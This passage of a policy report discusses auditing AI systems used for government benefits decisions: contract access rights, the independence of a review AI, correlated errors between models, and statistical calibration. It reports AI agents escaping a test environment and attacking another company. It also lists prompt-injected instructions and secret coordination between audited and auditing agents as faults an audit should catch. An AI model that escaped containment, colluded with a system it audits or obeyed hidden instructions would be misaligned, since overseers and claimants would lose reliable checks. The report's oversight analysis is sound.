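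Comparing real outcomes between groups requires data on who belongs to which group. New York City requires independent bias audits of automated hiring tools, and *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* describes how the city's rules limit these audits. Auditors must use records of real applicants if there are enough for a statistically significant result, and they may not infer anyone's race or sex. The calculation excludes applicants who did not state theirs, so an employer with thousands of records may still have too few usable ones. The auditor may then use artificial test data, but the rules give no explicit guidance on how to create it. A benefits agency can avoid this lack of group data by deciding beforehand what it may lawfully collect and whether its review AI may use it.

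### Contract terms and guidance in the United States

The General Services Administration (GSA), which runs many of the US government's shared purchasing contracts, issued a clause for buying large language models on 28 September 2026, effective 19 October. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) reports that the clause gives the government the right to run "automated assessments" of a model for bias, truthfulness, safety and other factors of the government's choosing. The government can also suspend use at any time. The clause may be the closest that current US contract terms come to authorising a review AI.

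The right also covers "unsolicited ideological content", and this breadth causes concern. Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, says in FedScoop's *‘Hallelujah’: Stakeholders react with praise and concern to GSA AI acquisitions clause* that she does not know exactly what the phrase means. She worries that officials could use it to refuse to work with a vendor whose content they dislike.

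The clause gives an agency some of the records it needs. According to MeriTalk's *GSA’s New AI Contract Safeguards Take Effect*, a system that reasons, retrieves documents or takes several steps must provide a summary of the steps it records. Other software can collect this summary through an interface, so a review AI could read the summary for every decision. The contractor does not have to explain the model's internal reasoning.

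Contractors must also give 30 days' written notice before adding or replacing a language model, according to Legal 500's *GSA's New AI Contracting Clause* (2026). Will reports a deadline of seven calendar days for giving notice of a change that materially worsens bias, safeguards or performance. The invented agency's system decides about 2,300 claims in seven days.

An agency that relied on the clause alone would still have three problems:

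- It applies only when a language model is a material feature of the purchase and government data goes into the model or comes out of it. A federal agency that bought fixed rules like Michigan's, or a regression formula like Kenya's, would get no rights from it.
- The government owns the data that it submits and the outputs, but Mondaq's *GSA Issues Final Rule On Large Language Model Procurements* (2026) notes that the definition of outputs leaves out logs and metadata. An agency could own a refusal letter without owning the log that explains it.
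- At the end of the contract, the contractor must delete government data and any model weights fine-tuned for the government, unless the contracting officer directs otherwise in writing. If the officer forgets, the agency may be unable to rerun a disputed decision.

An April 2025 memorandum, M-25-21, from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which issues rules for federal agencies, requires minimum safeguards for "high-impact" uses of AI, including testing before deployment. An agency without access to the code, model or data can query the system, or give test data to the vendor and receive the results. The second method is weak because the vendor sees the test data and runs the test itself. FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB* counts about 3,600 reported federal uses and finds that agencies vary substantially in how they disclose the high-impact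 ones.

M-25-22, a companion memorandum on buying AI, aims to keep agencies from becoming dependent on one vendor. In December 2025, OMB issued further guidance on buying language models. *White House AI Action Plan* (Edwards, 2026) reports that this guidance advises agencies not to require vendors to disclose specific model weights. Federal buyers are therefore unlikely to get a copy of a vendor's weights, but they could still ask to test a model that stays with the vendor.

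Agencies also have trouble learning from one another's contracts. In April 2026, the Government Accountability Office published a review of 44 AI contracts and agreements awarded between 2018 and 2025. FedScoop's *Agencies fall short on documenting AI acquisition best practices, GAO says* reports that the agencies examined were not systematically collecting lessons from these purchases, including which terms on data rights and testing worked. Officials at all of these agencies said they had to figure out how to buy AI on their own. The contracts may have included testing rights, but a new buyer would struggle to find out which ones did.

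### Regulators' powers in the European Union

The EU AI Act gives stronger powers to regulators, but not to buyers. It classes software as high-risk if public authorities use it to decide who is eligible for essential benefits. Under Article 74, market surveillance authorities, the regulators that check products on sale, can get full access to a high-risk system's documentation and to the data the provider used to train and test it. They can also demand the source code, but only if they need it to assess compliance and tests based on the data and documents have proved insufficient.

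These powers will matter little for benefits software until the duties behind them apply. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amending law of 27 July 2026 postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for uses such as benefits, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. A vendor may also have built its system on a general-purpose model. The European Commission has been able to enforce the rules for those models since 2 August 2026, and it can request access to a model through an interface or access to its source code.

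A benefits agency in an EU country would therefore still have to negotiate its own access. It could ask the regulator to act but could not require it to do so on a monthly schedule.

### Trade secrets, privacy and on-site inspection

Vendors have good reasons to limit access. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* calls the training procedure arguably the most valuable intellectual property in a commercial AI product, and notes that the law often protects such secrets. Under California's privacy statute, for example, a business need not disclose them in a risk assessment. Goyal and colleagues also cite research in which outsiders used query access to infer a model's characteristics, extract its training data or train an imitation. The vendor's logs may also contain personal data about people who never dealt with the agency requesting the logs.

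PSC (2026), a contractors' association, raised some of these concerns about the GSA clause. It welcomed revisions to an earlier draft that preserved contractors' ownership of their intellectual property, but asked for narrower government claims over data and inventions and warned about the cost of compliance. Some companies go further and argue that auditors don't need access to a system's internals at all. Casper and colleagues quote Google telling EU lawmakers in 2021 that there would "always be better methods" than direct access to source code, such as testing inputs and outputs. They call the claim unsubstantiated. Experiments by Goyal and colleagues suggest the claim is roughly right for measuring a fairness gap but wrong for detecting substituted answers.

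The objections are strongest when an auditor wants to take away a copy of the model. An agency that stored several vendors' weights would be an attractive target for thieves. Inspecting the model on the vendor's premises avoids much of this risk. Casper and colleagues suggest secure research environments, interfaces that let auditors analyse a model without copying it, and legal safeguards like those that protect audits in other industries.

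For an on-site inspection, the state may have to bring its AI to the vendor's building. The agency should then run the AI on its own sealed machine, because a vendor that could query the review AI freely could adjust its own system's decisions until they passed.

Investigators working on a vendor's premises can still learn too little if the terms of their access are narrow. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In the only external investigation, described by Goyal and colleagues, three researchers worked at OpenAI's offices for six days on seven questions agreed in advance. They could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could redact any non-public information from their report. California's AI safety law did not require OpenAI to report the breach, because the breach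 fell outside the law's definition of a critical safety incident.

The inquiry still produced important findings. METR, the research organisation that published it, reported that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack. But an investigator who finds something unexpected late in an inquiry needs to be able to ask further questions. The researchers also had no access to the model, so they could not rerun it to test their explanation of its behaviour.

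### The invented agency's contract

The hypothetical agency asks its vendor for a copy of the model's weights, and the vendor refuses. They agree instead that two of the agency's engineers may run their own tests on the vendor's machines at two days' notice, with no fixed list of questions. The vendor can ask to keep a trade secret out of the published report, but an outside lawyer decides each request, and no redaction may remove a finding about claimants.

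The vendor also agrees to send the agency a complete log every night. The agency owns the logs and keeps them for at least as long as a claimant can appeal. The vendor gives 30 days' notice of any change to the model or the rule, reports any loss of accuracy within one day, and keeps each old version in working order for two years. If the vendor builds on another company's model, it must get the same commitments from that company, because it cannot preserve a version that its supplier withdraws.

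The agency gives up access to the weights in exchange for raising its monthly allowance of test files from 200 to 1,000, enough for 300 pairs and 400 single files for which caseworkers have already worked out the correct decisions. Judging by the experiments, this is a good trade for finding differences between groups, but not for catching substituted answers. The agency therefore insists on sending the files unmarked and keeps the list of them on a machine the vendor cannot access.

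## Choosing a review AI that does not share the vendor's blind spots

The invented agency's contract gives it the vendor's logs and a monthly supply of test files, but it still needs a model to read them. Suppose it downloads an open-weight model and runs it on its own machines, where no company can withdraw or alter it. The vendor built its decision system on the same model. One applicant's payslip shows the month's pay beside the total for the year so far. The vendor's system mistakes that total for the month's income and refuses the claim. The review AI misreads the payslip in the same way and reports the refusal as correct.

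An agency that owns its review AI controls it, but the AI may still make the same mistakes as the vendor's system if the two were trained on similar data or with similar methods. Discussions of auditors' independence often leave this out. The safeguards in *Frontier AI Auditing*, for example, concern money, contracts and staff, so an agency could meet all of them while using the vendor's own model as its reviewer.

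### Three grades of independence

In *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (September 2026), Mohamed Chahine Ghanem and Baidaa Al-Bander of Keele University propose grading an audit from 0 to 3 on who controls the auditor, which components the auditor's AI shares with the audited system, and who could have altered the evidence unnoticed. The components include the underlying model, the data used to shape its behaviour, its tools, its safety filters and the machines that host it.

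| Grade | Who controls the auditor | What the two systems share | What the evidence is |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The audited party reviews itself | The same model and version, instructions, tools and hosting | The audited system's own account |
| 1 | A second team in the same organisation | Tools, filters or hosting, with a different version of the model | Logs that the provider controls |
| 2 | A separate organisation that the audited party pays | At most a cloud service, with a different model family, vendor and tools | Signed logs with an outside witness |
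| 3 | An auditor whom someone else appoints and pays, with enforceable access | No trained component, and each has its own route to the data | Records with hardware-signed proof of their origin |

An audit's grade is the lowest of its three grades, because a vendor seeking an undeserved clean report needs to defeat only one protection. A captured auditor will sign a false report, a reviewer built on the vendor's model can miss what the vendor missed, and altered records can support a false account. If a regulator appoints an auditor who runs the vendor's own model on self-reported logs, the appointment gets a 3 but the model and the logs each get a 0, so the audit gets a 0.

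If a vendor refuses to disclose which model it uses, Ghanem and Al-Bander cap the grade for shared components at 1, because they don't count an unknown model as independent. They point out that official guidance rarely covers shared models. The British government's AI Risk Management Toolkit, also from September 2026, recommends testers who are independent of the project team, but doesn't include a check for whether those testers use the same model as the system they test.

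The hypothetical agency would score 3 for control when it checks whether the vendor has earned its fee, because the vendor neither appoints nor pays the reviewers. If the audit checks whether the agency itself has treated claimants unlawfully, the score falls to 1, because the agency's staff are a second team in the same organisation. The nightly logs come from servers that the vendor controls, so the evidence also scores 1 until someone arranges for the logs to be signed and witnessed. A better model may find many more faults, but it cannot raise the audit's overall grade above 1.

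### The arithmetic of a shared miss

A shared miss is a fault that the vendor's checks and the review AI both miss. Let pA be the share of faults that the vendor's checks miss and pB the share that the review AI misses. If the misses are unrelated, the chance that both miss a given fault is pA·pB. Usually they are related, and the correlation r measures how closely. r is 0 if the misses are unrelated and 1 if both always miss the same faults.

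The formula follows from the definition of correlation. For each fault, write 1 if a checker misses it and 0 if the checker catches it. The standard deviation of these scores is √(p(1−p)). The covariance of the two checkers' scores is the chance that both miss, minus pA·pB, and r is that covariance divided by the product of the two standard deviations. Rearranging gives:

chance that both miss = pA·pB + r·√(pA(1−pA)·pB(1−pB))

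If each check misses 10% of faults, the chance that both miss a given fault is 0.01 + 0.09r, where r is the correlation between their misses. That chance is 1% at r = 0, about 5% at r = 0.44 and 10% at r = 1, where the second check catches no additional faults.

Suppose the vendor's software gets 2,000 of the invented agency's draft decisions wrong in a month and the vendor's own checks catch 1,800 of them. The other 200 go out to claimants. A review AI that misses 10% of faults overall would miss 20 of these 200 if its mistakes were unrelated to the vendor's, about 99 if they were correlated at r = 0.44, and all 200 at r = 1. The three reviewers would therefore score the same on a test of ordinary faults, although the third would catch none of the errors that the vendor's checks missed.

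### Nine models, two votes

An agency might hope to solve the problem by asking several models and taking a vote. If n reviewers all have the same correlation r with one another, their average is only as reliable as that of a smaller number of independent reviewers:

n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

If the errors of n reviewers have pairwise correlation r, the variance of their average is 1 + (n − 1)r times what it would be if the reviewers were independent. Dividing n by that factor gives the equivalent number of independent reviewers, which approaches 1/r as n grows. At r = 0.5, any number of reviewers is equivalent to at most two independent ones.

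The value of 0.44 comes from applying this formula to a real panel. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine models from seven families on 1,000 pairs of sentences. Each model had to decide whether the first sentence implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. One hundred people had labelled every pair, and Kohli took the majority label as correct. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.391, which makes the nine models worth 2.18 independent votes. In another task, the models chose the better of two answers. Their errors had a correlation of 0.44 there, which made the panel worth 1.99 votes.

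Ghanem and Al-Bander calculated r = 0.44 from the rounded figure of two votes. Using 0.391 instead would lower the chance of a shared miss from about 5.0% to 4.5%, so the rounding has little effect.

All nine models were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 pairs, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time. The majority vote was right on 72.0% of pairs and the best single model on 71.8%. Asking the models to reason step by step raised the correlation to 0.456.

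People disagree about many of these sentences, so some of the shared errors may be defensible readings. That cannot explain the whole result, because the nine models were still worth only 2.67 votes on the 179 pairs where at least 80% of people gave the same label. Kohli estimates that ten people would be worth four to six votes on the same tasks, although the calculation treats the annotators as interchangeable.

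Other panels have performed similarly. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports that ten open-weight models were worth 3.51 independent judges. In *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of product labelling for online shops, 21 combinations of model and prompt were worth about 2.6 votes.

Software engineers met this problem long before language models. In 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested 27 independently written versions of a program, all built to one specification. Ghanem and Al-Bander recount that the versions failed together far more often than independence would predict. Theorists in the 1980s explained that versions can fail together even without shared code because some inputs are hard for everyone. Choosing a model with no known link to the vendor's therefore cannot guarantee that r is zero.

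Engineers now estimate what share of a component's failures have a common cause. Under the safety standard IEC 61508, the expected share for programmable electronics of diverse design is roughly 0.5% to 5%. In Ghanem and Al-Bander's model, the corresponding share is about 46% when r = 0.44. The model assumes that some faults cause every reviewer with the same components to fail.

That assumption matters if the agency investigates a file whenever any one reviewer flags it, instead of counting votes. Taiko Toeda, who replicated the calculations, noted that faults might instead vary in difficulty, in which case extra reviewers would eventually catch nearly all of them. With a 10% miss rate and the same correlation between each pair, the chance that nine reviewers all miss a fault is 4.6% under the original assumption and 0.9% under Toeda's alternative. Telling the two apart would require tests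 with three or more reviewers. Each extra reviewer also adds false flags for staff to clear.

### Whether a different model family helps

A model family is a group of models with a common origin, such as a base model or a developer. Kohli found little benefit from mixing families. Errors correlated at about 0.44 between models from the same company, compared with 0.39 between models from different companies. The three pairs with the most similar errors were all from different companies, and the highest correlation was 0.60, between Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

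Other work found a larger difference. In *SynthAVE*, the correlation between models' errors was 0.53 within families and 0.34 between them. If two checkers each miss 10% of faults, both miss the same fault 5.8% of the time at the higher correlation and 4.1% at the lower. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* includes two judges built from Alibaba's Qwen models that differed only in the random seed used in training. Their errors had a correlation of 0.36 to 0.39, compared with an average of 0.24 between different models.

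*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) is the largest study of the question. It covers the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions, and of 349 models to another 12,032. When two models in the smaller group were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if they had chosen randomly among the wrong answers. In the larger group the figures were 42% and 13%. Two models were more likely to agree on errors if they shared a developer or a base architecture. Pairs of more accurate models also made more similar errors, even when the two came from different companies.

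A vendor's brand name is weak evidence of a model's origin. For example, a Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated relationship between the two. An agency that used one to check the other would have thought its reviewer was independent.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, also found among 130 models that mistakes became more similar as models became more capable, even when the models came from different developers. Harder questions explained little of this trend. Their measure of similarity subtracts the agreement expected from two models' accuracy alone and counts different wrong answers as disagreement.

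High correlations between AI models' errors deserve less weight when the models were forecasting. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reported correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions. When something unlikely happens, every sensible forecaster errs in the same direction, and that shared error isn't a blind spot. Benefits decisions are different because each has a right answer on the day someone makes it.

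*When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) reports the experiment closest to a review AI's task. Models checked one another's answers, and the study evaluated 37 of them on nine sets of problems, from Sudoku to social science. Checking helped most when the two models came from different families, less when they came from the same family, and least when a model checked itself. Models that solved the problems better were more likely to accept wrong answers from themselves or other models in their family, but slightly less likely to accept wrong answers from other families.

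This makes it worth insisting on a review AI from a different model family, although Kohli's results suggest the agency may gain little from it. The measured correlations vary with the task and none comes from a benefits audit, so an agency would have to measure its own.

### Self-preference and its rival explanation

Researchers also worry that language models favour text like their own. Goel and colleagues had nine models grade the answers of 39 others without an answer key. All nine gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after the researchers allowed for accuracy. For example, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B judged its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B to be right 71% of the time and Meta's Llama-3.1-70B 67%, although the Llama model scored 51% on a multiple-choice version of the questions and Qwen2.5-7B scored 41%.

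This can happen even if a judge does not recognise its own style. Without an answer key, it relies on its own knowledge, so it accepts a wrong answer that it would also have given. Kim and colleagues show that, for the same reason, judges overrate models less accurate than themselves and underrate more accurate ones.

Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, tested how much of a judge's apparent favouritism towards its own answers is real. They took questions on which the judge's own answer was wrong or worse than the alternative, and measured how likely the judge was to vote for it. They then replaced that answer with another model's wrong or inferior answer to the same question. If the judge was just as likely to vote for the substitute, it was confused by the question rather than partial to itself. On average, such confusion accounted for 89.6%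 of the self-preference they measured when they repeated four earlier studies.

Some bias remained. In a test of open-ended answers, Google's Gemma 2 9B was 22.9 percentage points more likely to vote for its own inferior answers than for those of other models. Among the larger Qwen2.5 models, this gap grew with size, from 4.9 points at 7 billion parameters to 11.9 points at 32 billion. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) concludes from the literature that most reported self-preference may be a measurement problem, while the cause of the rest is still disputed. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) cites studies that adjusted for answer quality and still found that judges favored their own model family.

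A wrongly refused claimant is no better off if the review AI passed the refusal out of confusion rather than favouritism. However, the two causes need different remedies. Removing the vendor's name and wording from a file might reduce favouritism, but it would not help a model that cannot work out the right answer.

### The 5.9% and 83.7% results

Ghanem and Al-Bander use their model to estimate how much independence is worth. Their imaginary case is an AI agent that compares a company's orders with its invoices. They consider four kinds of fault:

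- A supplier's note contains hidden instructions that suppress a warning.
- A duplicate invoice carries altered payment details.
- An operator rewrites the log afterwards.
- The audited agent and the auditing agent secretly coordinate.

In the weaker audit, an in-house team checks the provider's logs with a second agent from the same model family. This audit finds and reports an average of 3.0% of faults across the four kinds, with 5.9% for the first two kinds and none for the others. In the stronger audit, an outside firm uses another vendor's model, a rule-checking program and records that nobody can alter unnoticed. It finds and reports an average of 83.7% across the same four kinds.

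Both numbers are calculated from assumptions, not measured. For the weaker audit, Ghanem and Al-Bander assume that 90% of the second agent's misses have a cause it shares with the first, so it catches 9.9% of the faults that the first missed. They also assume that the in-house team reports 60% of what it finds, which reduces the result to 5.9% (0.6 × 9.9%). Other reasonable values give results from 2.0% to 15.7%. The stronger audit's result depends on assuming that only 5% of misses have a shared cause. If the rule-checking program doesn't reduce shared misses outside the checks it performs, the stronger audit's result for its worst kind of fault falls from 77.3% to 45.8%.

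Two other configurations bear on whether ownership is enough. An outside firm that reviews tamper-evident records with a model from the same family as the audited system finds 8.9% of the worst kind of fault. An in-house team with a different model, a rule-checking program and equally good records finds 51.6%. The size of this gap depends on the chosen parameters, but its direction is what one would expect from the correlation studies.

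The same calculations only partly support the weakest-link rule. Ghanem and Al-Bander compared all 64 combinations of the three grades with the share of the worst kind of fault that each combination would catch. Taking the lowest grade overstated the protection in 26.6% of combinations, while averaging the grades overstated it in 92.2%, so an average is clearly the wrong summary. Multiplying the grades overstated protection in only 15.6%, though it understated protection more often.

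The rule also discards useful information. Audits with an overall grade of 1 caught between 0% and 51.6%. The in-house team with the different model has grades of 1, 3 and 3, yet it outperforms an audit graded 2 in every column, which catches 45.8%. A strength in one column can make up for a weakness in another, and there is no reason to treat a 2 for control as equal to a 2 for evidence. Ghanem and Al-Bander therefore want auditors to publish all three grades. Their model also does not penalise false flags, so more auditing always scores better.

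The rule seems most useful for rejecting audits with a zero. Combinations with at least one zero caught 1.3% of the worst kind of fault on average, while the others caught 30.7%. Some of that difference comes from the assumption that self-review never reports anything.

### Weaker models and rule-checking programs

A state that insists on its own model may have to accept a less capable one, but the shared-miss formula shows that a weaker reviewer can be the better choice. If the vendor's own checks miss 10% of faults, a strong reviewer that also misses 10% at r = 0.44 would leave about 5% of all faults missed by both. A weaker reviewer that misses 30% would leave only 3% missed by both, provided its misses are unrelated to the vendor's. The weaker reviewer would therefore find more of the errors that get past the vendor and reach claimants.

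The advantage disappears once the weaker model's correlation with the vendor exceeds about 0.14, and most average correlations measured between different models are well above that. The pattern of underrating better models suggests that a weaker reviewer may also flag many correct decisions because it cannot follow them. Lu and colleagues found that models that solve problems more accurately also tend to check them more accurately. Choosing a poor model in the hope that it will err differently is unlikely to work.

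A less capable model can still be enough for a narrow task. In the same experiments, checking brought the largest gains in mathematics and logic, where a reader can follow each step. It is even easier to check whether a document cited in a refusal letter exists. Deciding whether someone meant to deceive the agency is much harder, and a weak reviewer would probably create extra work for staff with little benefit.

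Training on the task can also matter more than a model's size. Goel and colleagues compared models of 1 to 3 billion parameters trained on a particular task with models of 7 to 9 billion parameters without that training. Over 15 language tasks, the smaller, trained models were 4.1 percentage points more accurate on average. The tasks used short benchmark questions rather than case files, and all the models were small by current standards.

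Some checks, such as the income limit in the invented statute, need no language model. Once each household's income and size are in a database, a short program can recompute all 10,000 decisions, give the same result every time and show exactly why it flagged a case. A language model could do this too, but it would be slower and might get some of the sums wrong. On shared components, Ghanem and Al-Bander give their highest grade only to audits that use models from several vendors or fixed programs like this one, which share no training with the vendor's system.

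Like a language model, the program can still repeat a wrong income figure or a misreading of the statute. It also checks only what its programmer thought of. In the payslip example, it would compare the yearly total with the monthly limit and confirm the refusal, so a person or a model has to read the payslip first.

### The options for a state-owned model

The last option below is not state-owned, but public bodies already use it.

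| Option | What the state controls | Likely overlap with the vendor | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Train a public model | The weights, training data and method | Known in detail, though much of the web text is common to both | High cost, and probably lower capability |
| Run an open-weight model | The weights and the machines | Very large if the vendor used the same model, and otherwise hard to trace | The developer may not disclose the training data |
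| Train an open-weight model further on benefits cases | The weights, the machines and the extra training | Many of the base model's blind spots remain | Past decisions may teach it past errors |
| License a commercial model | Its own files and instructions | Depends on the supplier and may change | The supplier can alter or withdraw the model |

Switzerland's Apertus is an example of the first option. Two public universities, ETH Zurich and EPFL, released it in 2025 with the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre, in versions with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. They published the training data and methods as well as the weights, so an auditor can find out what the model learned from, which is impossible with most commercial models and many open-weight ones. This makes overlap with the vendor's training data easier to trace but doesn't remove it. As Grogan notes, developers train large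 models mostly on public internet text, and a public institution draws on much of the same material.

People disagree about how much capability a government loses by avoiding commercial models. Grogan claims that open models had matched commercial ones for most tasks by early 2026. He also notes that the leading open reasoning models came mostly from Chinese institutions, which some governments may not want inside a benefits agency, even on sealed machines. A general ranking would not be enough for a benefits agency, which needs to know how each candidate performs on the agency's own case files.

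An agency may choose a review AI for convenience before anyone measures how much it overlaps with the vendor's system. Graham reports that the US Veterans Affairs inspector general uses Copilot Chat, which carries little risk of a shared blind spot because the office is inspecting healthcare facilities. If the same office used Copilot Chat to audit a decision system built on the same underlying model, the auditor would be public, but the review would get a grade of 0 for shared components.

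### The invented agency's choice

The hypothetical agency's contract requires the vendor to name the base model and report any change to it. The vendor can do this without handing over its weights. The agency then rules out every model from the base model's family, including versions that other companies have renamed or trained further.

Two open-weight candidates remain. On the agency's test material, the first misses 10% of faults, and its misses correlate at 0.5 with the vendor's. The second misses 20%, with a correlation of 0.1. By the shared-miss formula, the first would overlook about 110 of the 200 wrong decisions that get past the vendor each month, and the second about 64. The agency therefore picks the second, although it misses more faults overall. The choice is provisional because the agency has not yet counted how many correct decisions each model flags.

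The correlations are rough estimates. If the vendor's system gets 2% of decisions wrong, the 400 single test files in the monthly allowance would produce only about eight errors, far too few to show whether the review AI makes mistakes on the same cases. So the agency has to write unusually difficult files, such as payslips with several totals, and combine results from several months.

It also writes a rule-checking program for the income limits and uses the language model only for documents and refusal letters. A lawyer who did not work on the vendor's specification checks the program against the statute. Each month, caseworkers reread a random sample of the files that both the program and the model passed, because any fault that all the software missed will be in those files.

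## Measuring how often the review AI is right

The invented agency has chosen a review AI that misses about 20% of faults, but does not yet know how many correct decisions the AI would flag. A model that flagged every file would catch every fault but be useless. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* therefore recommends that auditors report the detection rate (the share of real faults that the review AI flags) and the false-flag rate (the share of correct decisions that it flags) only together.

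Calibration means measuring both rates before relying on the review AI. The agency does this by running the AI on decisions that people have already determined to be right or wrong, much as a laboratory calibrates a scale by weighing objects of known mass.

### The test set

Two caseworkers each decide every claim from the statute and the file. Neither sees the vendor's decision, the review AI's verdict or the other caseworker's answer, because people tend to move towards a computer's answer once they have seen it. They may answer that the file holds too little evidence to decide. An appeals officer decides the cases where they disagree, and the vendor's decision counts as wrong if it conflicts with the final answer.

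The agency should publish how often the caseworkers agreed, with an allowance for luck. Cohen's kappa is the usual measure:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If two caseworkers each refuse 40% of claims, they would agree on 52% by chance (0.6² + 0.4²), so agreement on 95% gives a kappa of 0.90. A low kappa would mean that the statute or the files are ambiguous, and some of the review AI's apparent mistakes might then be reasonable readings.

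The agency takes 800 correct decisions from a random selection of past files. Wrong decisions are harder to find because they are rare. If 5% of decisions are wrong, staff would have to read about 4,000 random files to find 200, which would take 4,000 hours in total if two caseworkers each spent half an hour on every file. The agency instead uses 100 decisions that tribunals overturned on appeal and 100 errors that staff deliberately put into the files.

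To plant a fault, staff take a correctly decided file and change one thing to make the decision wrong. They might apply last year's income limit, or remove the payslip that supports a refusal. A colleague then confirms that the decision is now wrong. Staff also make harmless edits to some of the correct files, because a model could otherwise score well by detecting edits.

The vendor must not see the test material. A vendor that knew which faults the review AI misses could stop spending money on preventing them. The test files must also stay out of the review AI's training data, which takes care if the state trains its model further on past benefits cases. An open-weight model may already have been trained on published appeal rulings, so the agency prefers unpublished rulings or ones issued after the model's release. Staff who adjust the model's instructions practise on a separate batch of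 files, because tuning the instructions to the test set would inflate the model's score.

### Results by fault and by claimant

In the invented test, the review AI flags 160 of the 200 wrong decisions and 40 of the 800 correct ones. Its detection rate is 80% and its false-flag rate is 5%. The first figure hides large differences:

| Kind of fault (50 of each) | Flagged |
|---|---|
| Income or household size copied wrongly | 48 |
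| Wrong version of the rule applied | 46 |
| Stated reason not supported by the file | 40 |
| Decision made without necessary evidence | 26 |

Fifty cases of each kind give only rough rates. For 40 out of 50, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 67% to 89%, so the agency should not give much weight to the gap between the second and third rows. The review AI's weakness on missing evidence is too large to be due to chance.

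Research on a similar task suggests that this weakness is realistic. For *Learning When Not to Decide*, Afane, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) worked with Colorado's labour department on 250 questions about unemployment benefits. They deliberately left out facts that an official would need from 56% of the questions, so the right answer to those was to ask for more information before deciding. Four commercial AI systems answered 84% to 90% of the complete cases correctly, but averaged only 15% on the incomplete ones. Claude Sonnet 4.5 declared the claimant ineligible in 68% of the incomplete cases, although none contained a disqualifying fact. Newer models have since replaced the ones in the study, and the systems were deciding claims rather than reviewing decisions. But a review AI with the same weakness would have approved many of Michigan's fraud findings, where the evidence of intent was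 missing.

The agency also splits the false flags by claimant group. Suppose 100 of the 800 correct files contain translated documents, and the review AI flags 12 of them and 28 of the other 700. It would then falsely flag files with translated documents three times as often as the others (12% against 4%). A false flag on a refusal takes up staff time, but one on an award could delay payment to someone entitled to it.

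### From 880 flags to an error rate

The agency now runs the review AI on the month's 10,000 decisions, and it flags 880. That does not mean that 8.8% of the decisions are wrong, because some flags are false and some wrong decisions have no flag. Let f be the share of decisions flagged, d the detection rate, s the share of correct decisions that the AI passes (here 95%) and e the true error rate. Flags come from wrong decisions that the AI catches and correct ones that it doesn't pass:

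f = d·e + (1 − s)(1 − e)

Solving for e gives a formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test:

e = (f + s − 1) / (d + s − 1) = (0.088 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.95 − 1) ≈ 5.1%

About 507 of the month's decisions are therefore wrong. The review AI flagged about 405 of them and passed about 100. The other 475 flags are false, so only 46% of flags point to real errors. A vendor that made no mistakes would still receive about 500 flags, so a contract should never tie a penalty to the raw number of flags.

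The test set could mislead the agency, because the review AI's count of wrong decisions was accurate only at the error rate the agency had chosen. The agency had made 200 of the 1,000 files wrong, and the AI flagged exactly 200 because its misses and false flags cancelled out. When errors are rarer, there are far more correct decisions than wrong ones, so false flags outnumber misses and the count is too high.

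Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply the Rogan–Gladen formula to language models that grade other models' answers. They show that the formula still works when errors are more or less common in the live material than in the test set, provided the detection and false-flag rates are the same in both. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, a 2026 comparison of correction methods, adds the condition that the judge must do better than guessing. If the detection rate equalled the false-flag rate, flags would carry no information and the formula would divide by zero.

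### Why the range is 3% to 7%

The 5.1% is an estimate, and much of its uncertainty comes from the test set. Lee and colleagues combine the sources of error in one variance formula. With the invented agency's sample sizes, it reads:

variance of e = [ f(1 − f)/10,000 + (1 − e)²·s(1 − s)/800 + e²·d(1 − d)/200 ] / (d + s − 1)²

The three terms in the square brackets are about 8.0, 53.5 and 2.1 millionths. Dividing their sum by 0.75² and taking the square root gives a standard error of about 1.06 percentage points and a 95% range of roughly 3% to 7%. The middle term, which reflects the 800 correct test decisions, accounts for 84% of the variance.

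Most of the uncertainty in the corrected error rate comes from the false-flag rate. Forty false flags in 800 are consistent with a true false-flag rate anywhere from about 3.5% to 6.5%. At 3.5% the corrected error rate would be 6.9%, and at 6.5% it would be 3.1%. Uncertainty in the detection rate moves the corrected error rate only between 4.7% and 5.5%. Adding 200 wrong decisions to the test set would barely narrow the margin of error, while adding 800 correct ones would cut it from 2.1 points to 1.6. For a fixed total of 1,000 test decisions, the rule that Lee and colleagues derive would use about 840 correct ones. The agency keeps 200 wrong ones because it also wants a detection rate for each kind of fault.

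Published studies often use smaller sets. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), which compares AI and human reviews of scientific papers, used the same formula to correct a model's verdicts on 65,704 pairs of review comments. The model had correctly matched 61 of 70 similar pairs and correctly rejected 91 of 94 dissimilar ones. With three false matches in 94, the true rate could plausibly be from about 1% to 9%. The paper accounts for this uncertainty in its results, but it assumes that rates measured on pairs involving AI reviews apply to pairs of human reviews, which it acknowledges is untested.

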